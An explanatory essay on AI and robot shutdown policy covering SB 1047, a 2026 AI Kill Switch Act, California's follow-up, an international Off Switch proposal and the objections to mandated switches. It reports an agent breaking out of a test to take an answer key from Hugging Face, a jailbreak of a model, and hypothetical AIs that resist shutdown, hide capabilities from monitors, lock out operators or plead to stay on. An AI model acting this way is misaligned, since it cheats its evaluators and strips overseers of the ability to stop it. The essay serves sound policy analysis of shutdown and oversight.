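California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, was the best-known early attempt to require a shutdown capability. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers would have had to set up safety protocols before training began and be able to shut their models down. The bill would also have created a new state agency.

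The bill defined "full shutdown" as ending the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and modified version that the developer controlled. This excluded copies that other people had downloaded; otherwise, no developer could have complied after publishing a model's weights. The developer also had to describe in advance the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown, so it would normally have made the decision itself.

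Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous. His objection applies fairly well to robots, which often run small models on board.

Newsom then asked a group of academics and AI experts to help design workable rules. Their report recommended keeping SB 1047's protections for whistleblowers but did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. SB 53, the law that followed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut down their models.

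### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down".

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to a company only if the computing used to develop its model cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If an hour on one chip costs $2, that is 50 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for about seven months. The company must also offer the model to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would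 have to update these definitions every year.

Such a company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When the department writes the detailed rules, it must also consider gentler measures: throttling, disabling a single capability, and moving whatever depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The backup would matter most to people who use robots, particularly when an interruption could injure someone. If a robot is holding a patient's blood vessel closed when its model is shut down, something else has to take over.

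The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
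- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of these requires anyone to have been hurt, so the Secretary could act before a disaster. But the Secretary has to know about the incident first, and a company has 15 days to report it. In that time, an agent could copy itself to other computers and be out of reach.

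A company that receives an order must save the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check, for example by audit or inspection. Saving the weights makes the shutdown reversible and lets investigators study what went wrong, but somebody could also steal or restart the saved model.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. A model could therefore be off for months before a judge decides whether the order was lawful.

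Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the higher fine would cost it about two weeks' revenue for each day it disobeyed. A company earning $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop. The department can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company would find it harder to treat a court order as a business expense.

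### The breach that the sponsors cited

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The sponsors cited the breach as an example of the risks they wanted to address, but the posted draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026) points out.

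The bill may not cover that breach. It covers only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies to systems that a company offers to others. The agent was taking part in an internal evaluation and used a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

A government lawyer could reply that the test ended when the agent got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which another company's systems are not. The lawyer would have more trouble answering the objection that the model was unreleased. Congress could fix this by covering any model above the cost threshold from the start of training, as SB 1047 would have done. That seems worthwhile, since a developer's newest and least understood models are usually unreleased.

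By 19 October the bill had 12 cosponsors, including Moran and one other Republican, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

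Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. Before the midterms, President Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. But *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes AI as one of the few policy areas with bipartisan support.

### California's second attempt

Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026, two years after the veto. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to AI safety law by 16 November. The agency had to assess whether it would be feasible and effective to require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation regularly verifying that it worked. The order did not itself require anyone to build one.

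The recommendations, published on 18 November, would require companies to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models if needed, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

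Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that the recommendations describe several layers of intervention rather than a simple on-off switch. This makes sense for a model running on hundreds of servers, where staff might need to suspend an account, revoke credentials and close down a data centre in turn. A lawyer whom Newsweek consulted compared a compulsory kill switch to a fire extinguisher that a business must keep on its premises. The comparison fits the company's duty to have a shutdown protocol, but not the state's power to order a shutdown, which is more like a fire officer's power to close a building.

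California would also require companies to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. Faster reporting may matter as much as the emergency power itself, because officials cannot order a shutdown for an incident they haven't heard about.

Independent verification will take longer to arrange. Newsom's order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for the organisations that would do it. Those organisations will then have to decide what counts as proof. They would learn little from reading a company's shutdown plan. A proper test would be a drill in which the company shut down a model and the verifier checked whether any servers still responded. The company could use an old model with few customers, but a drill on its busiest model would be more convincing.

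None of this binds companies until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside audits of AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers instead of waiting.

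Congress could still limit what California does. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on frontier AI, would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Those areas do not include shutdown orders, but California's plan depends on audits and incident reports to make such orders work. In a summary that one of the bill's sponsors published on 19 November, states could keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Lieu would likewise reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards.

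### Britain's refusal and an international "Off Switch"

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The title of Hale's (2026) report, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* created in the US, summarises the objection that a national switch would not reach the systems people fear most. Britain can order a data centre in Slough to close, but not one in Virginia.

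The objection is weaker for robots. A warehouse robot in Leeds is subject to British law even if its planner runs in Virginia, and Parliament could require the warehouse's operator to be able to revoke the planner's credentials. That would protect people near the robot, but it would not stop a dangerous model from acting elsewhere.

An international agreement could close the gap between countries. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the early theoretical research on corrigibility. They believe the current course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction.

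Barnett and Scher's Off Switch would be the ability to monitor frontier AI, evaluate it and enforce restrictions on it, which is very different from the off-switch in the theory of agents. Governments would build it before agreeing whether to use it. Barnett and Scher want it to be used eventually for a global moratorium, until researchers can show that it is safe to resume. They think this might take decades. But they argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the ability to stop, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other threats to national security.

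Governments would rely mainly on controlling computing power. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are easier to find and count than copies of a file. Barnett and Scher list about 400 questions for researchers, including how governments could use controls on chips to enforce a long moratorium, which computers they would need to monitor, and how much computing power frontier models will need. The last question is crucial because more developers could escape notice if they learn to train equally dangerous models with far fewer chips.

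In Barnett and Scher's judgement, the risk of losing control of AI would be low with an Off Switch and a halt, and high if governments continue to regulate lightly. The low rating assumes that countries would build the system and comply with it. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that this approach would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

They also consider a world in which countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to sabotage it. Sabotage could shut down a data centre without its owner's consent, but they rate the risk of war in that world as high.

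### What each proposal would stop

| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would decide | What would trigger it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Training of a covered model, and all copies the developer controlled | Normally the developer | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan | Vetoed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | A covered company's model, or some accounts or uses of it | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | A covered incident outside testing | In committee |
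| California's recommendations (2026) | Dangerous AI models | The state | An emergency | Awaiting legislation |
| Barnett and Scher's Off Switch (2025) | Frontier AI development and deployment worldwide | Governments acting together | A political decision to halt | A research proposal |

None of these would help much in an ordinary robot accident. Suppose the model that plans for the 50 robots misreads a camera picture and one robot kills the kneeling worker. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, one death is too few to count as a covered incident, and a misread picture probably isn't a loss-of-control scenario, since the model was still pursuing the goal its developer intended. The stop button, the scanner and workplace safety law would have to deal with it. If the model had deliberately sent false readings to the operator's screen, however, that would count under the Act even if nobody were hurt,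 because it is concealment from a monitoring mechanism.

The proposals would also be hard to apply to a warehouse that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own robots. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the warehouse, because it does not offer the model to anyone else or earn $500 million from it. A developer that only publishes weights would probably be outside the bill too, because it hosts nothing. The Secretary would have to consider how companies release their weights when updating the definitions, and could try to extend the bill to such developers. But those developers could not obey a shutdown order, because only people in the warehouse could turn the robots off.

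## Who should control the switch, and what are the objections to requiring one?

Most of the serious objections to a mandate concern remote switches, which let whoever controls them stop ten thousand robots without seeing any of them. A compulsory stop button on a robot's body raises few questions about who holds power, because whoever presses it has to stand next to the robot.

### The case for a mandate

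As Gervais points out in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, no designer can list everything that might go wrong with a learning machine. Gervais draws on Stuart Russell, who thinks people may never be able to rule out in advance every disastrous way a machine could pursue its objective. For example, Lieu (2026) says in *AI is already too powerful* that OpenAI's model broke out of a cybersecurity test to get the answer key from Hugging Face's servers. A kill switch helps with surprises like this because it works whatever the cause.

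Robots can also do irreversible harm. A safe robot stopped by mistake can usually start again within minutes, but a crushed hand may never recover. The option to stop a robot is therefore worth having even if people seldom need it.

Someone must also be legally responsible for what a robot does. A court can't usefully fine or imprison a robot, a problem that Gervais, following John Danaher, calls the "retribution gap", so the law can only act on the people who make, sell and use robots. Gervais wants courts to be able to hold programmers or their employers liable if they leave out a kill switch or fail to use it when ordered. A duty to fit a switch would give courts something definite to check. Deem went further in the 2017 London debate, claiming that liability becomes impossible without a switch.

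The economic argument is that a manufacturer which pays for only part of the harm its robots do will spend too little on stopping them. It gains from fitting a better stop system only if

s × (p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) × H > C

where s is the share of the harm it pays for, p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub> are the chances of a serious injury without and with the system, H is the total cost of an injury and C is the cost of the system. Say the system costs €200 per robot and cuts the chance of an injury over the robot's life from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. If an injury costs €1 million in all, the system prevents €800 of expected harm. A manufacturer that bears 20% of the harm saves only €160, so it leaves the system out, although fitting it would have made everyone together €600 better off.

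*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that commercial incentives push AI companies to put advances before safeguards. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts, American states have a political opportunity and a moral duty to protect people.

An economist might reply that lawmakers should make the manufacturer pay for all the harm and let it choose its own precautions. In the example, any share above 25% would be enough. But a mandate applies before anyone gets hurt, whereas damages have to be collected afterward. Gervais points out that the liable company may be hard to identify or in a country the court can't reach, and a small company may go bankrupt long before it has paid for a disaster.

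Whether a new law is needed depends on the machine. Most industrial robots in Europe must already have an emergency stop, so the argument there is mainly about household robots and the remote models that direct robots. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

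### Who decides, what stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier ask who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The US government answered these questions rather poorly in June 2026.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models had been out for three days, according to *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Americans lost access too because no one had built a switch that could cut off only foreign nationals.

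The two sides disagreed about whether the order was justified. A tester, reportedly Amazon, had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak let people use the model as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. No independent body had settled the facts before the models went offline.

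The legal basis was doubtful too. The department used export controls, which Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that the letter required a licence for the models and did not mention individual answers. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for such orders. War on the Rocks argues that the same process should apply to every developer whose models raise comparable concerns.

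A government department issued the June order, but the power to stop a robot or its model could be held by four other parties, each of which knows something the others don't.

| Who holds the switch | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User or bystander | Sees the danger and can act within seconds | Can't tell whether other robots have the same fault |
| Operator | Knows what work depends on the robot | Loses money with every stop |
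| Maker | Can spot a fault that appears at many sites | Loses sales by admitting it |
| Regulator | Can order several companies to act together | Learns of the danger late and may act for political reasons |
| Court | Hears both sides and gives reasons | Is too slow for most emergencies |

The people who decide on a shutdown may not be the ones who can carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) calls whoever has technical control of a switch its "intervention owner". Before ordering a shutdown, an official needs to find out where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism, how to reach them and how to check that the shutdown worked. If a warehouse robot runs a downloaded model, for example, the intervention owner is the warehouse.

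Colgan and colleagues think current proposals pay too much attention to who should decide and too little to how anyone would carry out the decision. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI system quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even then, backup power might keep the system running, as it did at data centres during two recent grid connection failures.

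Makers are faster, but not fast enough to protect someone standing near a robot. According to Alex Goryachev, writing on a personal website, OpenAI told members of Congress in September 2026 that its staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert about a severely misbehaving model before a shutdown. The warehouse robot could travel 2.7 kilometres in that time, though 30 minutes may be quick for a company with many customers.

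A sensible rule would require stricter checks for shutdowns that affect more robots. Anyone should be able to stop the robot in front of them, and the operator should be able to stop every robot on the site. In an emergency, a regulator could stop every robot that uses a particular model without asking a court first, but should have to justify the order to a court within days. Court review would limit how long a bad order could last, but wouldn't prevent one.

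### Hijacked and misused switches

In early 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or the horns would not stop. Their dealer had fitted each car with a box that let staff block the ignition over a wireless network if the buyer fell behind on payments. Police arrested a former employee and accused him of using a colleague's login after the dealer laid him off and closed his account. The trouble ended when the dealer reset its passwords.

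The remote switch worked as designed, but the person using it should no longer have had access, and didn't need to break any encryption. The box could not stop a car that was already moving, so the drivers were stranded but not endangered. A remote switch for robots should likewise only be able to start a safe stop, so that a hijacker could cause a great deal of disruption but couldn't steer a robot into anyone.

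A company could also use a robot's switch the way the dealer ordinarily uses the box. It could sell a care robot on instalments and switch it off after a missed payment, leaving an old man without the machine that helps him out of bed. A law that requires a remote switch for safety should therefore forbid companies to use it to collect debts.

An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that a compulsory kill switch would advertise a built-in weakness in every American AI agent. It compares the switch to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while guaranteeing the government access. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data the government relied on, keeping the encryption but blocking the government's access. The article wrongly says the flaw let unauthorised people exploit that access. For a robot, the closest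 parallel to Blaze's finding would be an owner who disconnects a compulsory switch but makes it look active to an inspector.

The security objection is strongest if officials get their own technical means of stopping a machine, since thieves and foreign spies could steal those means. But a government can have the authority to order a shutdown without being able to perform one itself. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, the company would carry out the order on its own systems. The company would still have to protect the people and passwords involved, as it already must.

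A two-person rule, which requires two people to trigger a shutdown, would have made the Texas attack harder. It also slows a genuine shutdown. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of getting any one employee's login, and each employee is available 90% of the time. If these chances are independent, the rules compare as follows.

| Who must approve a shutdown | Chance that an attacker can trigger it | Chance that staff can trigger it at once |
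|---|---|---|
| One named person | 1% | 90% |
| Two named people | 0.01% | 81% |
| Any two of three people | 0.03% | 97% |

Requiring any two of three people is both safer and faster than relying on one. In practice, their chances of being tricked aren't independent, because an email that fools one employee may well fool the others. The rule makes sense only for wide shutdowns, since nobody should have to find a colleague before stopping a robot that is about to hit someone.

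Logs can't prevent an attack, but police in Texas used access records to find their suspect. Logs would also show whether a manufacturer had switched off robots for a reason it didn't admit. They work best if the people who hold the switch can't edit them.

A local override lets someone beside the robot overrule a remote stop. It is the most awkward safeguard because a nurse may need it to finish lowering a patient, but a thief or an owner defying a lawful order would use it too. Designers could limit the override to about a minute of slow movement while someone holds down a control, which is enough time to free a person but not for the robot to go back to work. The override should never cancel an emergency stop that someone else has pressed.

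Governments can misuse a switch without any hacking. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic, a company the Pentagon had already blacklisted, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Some people abroad read the order as a weapon against them. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that the order may have reflected a real security concern or a disproportionate reaction, but that nobody should read it as a deliberate kill switch against Europe. That seems a fair judgement of motive, but a warehouse in Lyon whose robots depended on Fable 5 would have lost its planner whatever the motive was.

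### People who depend on the machine

The June shutdown came without warning or a transition period, and the US lifted its restrictions only after several weeks. According to CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, an order meant to stop cyberattacks hurt the people defending against them, because those defenders had been using the same models. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown that disrupts their daily work.

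Shutting down robots in a care home or a hospital can cause injuries even if every robot stops safely. For example, 1,000 care robots might work in the homes of older people who live alone, each calling for help if its owner falls. If a faulty update gives each robot a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of seriously injuring its owner, the fleet causes an average of 0.1 serious injuries a day. If each owner falls once every two years, there are about 1.4 falls a day. If one fall in ten does serious harm unless help comes quickly, switching off all the robots causes about 0.14 serious injuries a day, which is more than the fault causes.

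The result reverses if the owners also wear cheap alarm buttons that bring help after 80% of such falls. The shutdown then causes only about 0.03 serious injuries a day, and the manufacturer should switch the robots off. A machine that people rely on therefore needs a backup as well as a kill switch, or whoever controls the switch will have good reason not to use it.

Stopping only part of a system also helps. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that the software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency a customer's whole account. A care robot's switch could similarly disable its arms and legs but leave its microphone and alarm on, because the fault that makes the robot dangerous may not affect the parts it uses to call for help.

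This weakens the objection from dependence but doesn't remove it. Some functions can't be separated, such as a surgical robot's grip and the software that guides it. And a hospital that replaces its night staff with robots may have no fallback left.

### False assurance

Gervais supports compulsory kill switches but calls them necessary and far from sufficient. A switch may be badly designed, the machine may resist it, or copies of the system may keep running elsewhere. Gervais suggests dealing with copies by making owners install updates, for example as a condition of insuring a self-driving car, so that the switch reaches all the software on the market. This would probably work for ordinary owners, but hijackers could attack the update channel.

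A machine might also manipulate the people who control the switch. Gervais compares this to social media feeds that sway voters by selecting what they see. The manipulation wouldn't need to be sophisticated, since some people in the laboratory left a robot running because it pleaded to stay on. Finally, a switch can't repair harm already done. Gervais therefore wants other rules as well, including limits on autonomy where the risks clearly outweigh the benefits, and an insurance scheme for victims when nobody can fairly be held liable.

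The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. It concludes that lawmakers should concentrate on testing, security and resilience. The scenario is a good argument against a switch that depends on a password, but a weak one against a relay that cuts the power to a robot's motors.

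In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a stranger objection, that a safety measure that works for a while may make the eventual failure worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so instead of breaking a few bones she may die. They argue that if AI is certain to fail, a measure that postpones the first failure means the AI will be more powerful when it fails.

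The argument rests on four assumptions:

- A serious failure will certainly happen.
- The more powerful people expect the AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
- The safety measure raises the expected power of the AI at that first failure.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If the harm an AI could do doubles every year, starting from 1 unit, a failure after two years does 4 units of harm and a failure after five years does 32. A kill switch that delayed the failure by those three years would be worth having only if it also cut the resulting harm by more than seven-eighths, to less than 4 units.

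Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can become that reliable. Every measure depends on people who make rules, write code or build devices that cut the power, and all of these can fail. They object less to measures that both prevent a fall and soften it, such as handles fixed to the rock that the climber can grab on the way down. A kill switch may be more like a handle than chalk, since people use it after something has gone wrong.

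The argument hardly applies to an ordinary robot. By "failure", Cappelen and colleagues mean something like an event directly responsible for 10,000 deaths or more, and they exempt precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because these don't make the instruments more dangerous over time. Similarly, adding a stop button to a warehouse robot doesn't make next year's model heavier and more dangerous. But an operator who trusts the button too much might raise the robot's speed limit or remove a fence, which would be a smaller version of the same problem.

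The worry is more realistic for frontier models. A government that believes it can shut down any model may allow companies to build more dangerous ones, and Cappelen and colleagues note that AI that seems safe will attract more funding. Still, the argument assumes that failure is certain, which is a very strong assumption, and it considers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but everyone should still save it if the other attacks will happen anyway. Withholding chalk from a climber helps only if the climber gives up after a small fall, and AI companies may resume development after a failure.

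### Would rights for AI rule out a switch?

Some people oppose legal rights for AI because they fear these rights would protect a dangerous system from shutdown. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) attributes this worry to the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Microsoft's AI head Mustafa Suleyman, and the physicist Max Tegmark. If an AI had something like a right to life, a court might treat switching it off like killing a person.

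Alexander and Simon do not think current systems qualify for such rights, and they don't recommend building any that would. They ask what US law should do if somebody builds one anyway. The problem would arise only if the law recognised the AI as a natural person, the status it gives human beings. If the law treated the AI as a company instead, the state could dissolve it.

Their answer depends on the difference between suspension and deletion. They use "kill switch" only for a device that permanently destroys a system, and "off-switch" for one that suspends it and saves its weights and current state so that it can resume where it left off. They assume that an AI person would have a right to continued existence. Suspension would leave that right intact and restrict only the AI's liberty, which governments already restrict when they quarantine people with infectious diseases or commit people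 to psychiatric hospitals against their will.

A court balancing the two sides' rights would look for the least restrictive measure that kept people safe, so deletion would be hard to justify if suspension were enough. US courts use a test from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide how much procedure the government owes someone before taking something away. They weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest.

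Alexander and Simon sketch a procedure based on quarantine. A trusted monitoring AI without personhood would suspend a dangerous AI immediately. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restore it. Because the suspended AI would be off during the hearing, a representative it had chosen in advance would speak for it. The board would have to review the case regularly, because a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion. For a robot, this would mean that anyone could press the emergency stop at once, before any legal arguments.

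They also argue that rights could make shutdown easier, because an AI that is guaranteed to be restarted has less reason to resist. This is plausible, but even if a warehouse robot is guaranteed a restart tomorrow, shutting it down stops it from delivering today's boxes, so it may still gain by blocking the button with a pallet. And in the off-switch game, the robot defers because it learns something useful from the human's decision, and a promise of revival does not change that.

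Their legal argument also doesn't address a practical form of the worry. Some people already hesitate to switch off a small robot that says it is afraid of the dark. They might hesitate longer if they knew it was legally a person, even if the law allowed them to switch it off.

Saving the system's state may be difficult too. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but weights alone don't record what a particular robot was doing or had learned since it left the factory. Alexander and Simon suggest that a lasting identity may be easiest to establish in a robot that holds its own long-term memory and can't be backed up. Engineers would have to make sure such a robot's memory survived a sudden loss of power, or an emergency stop could destroy the individual the law was meant to protect.
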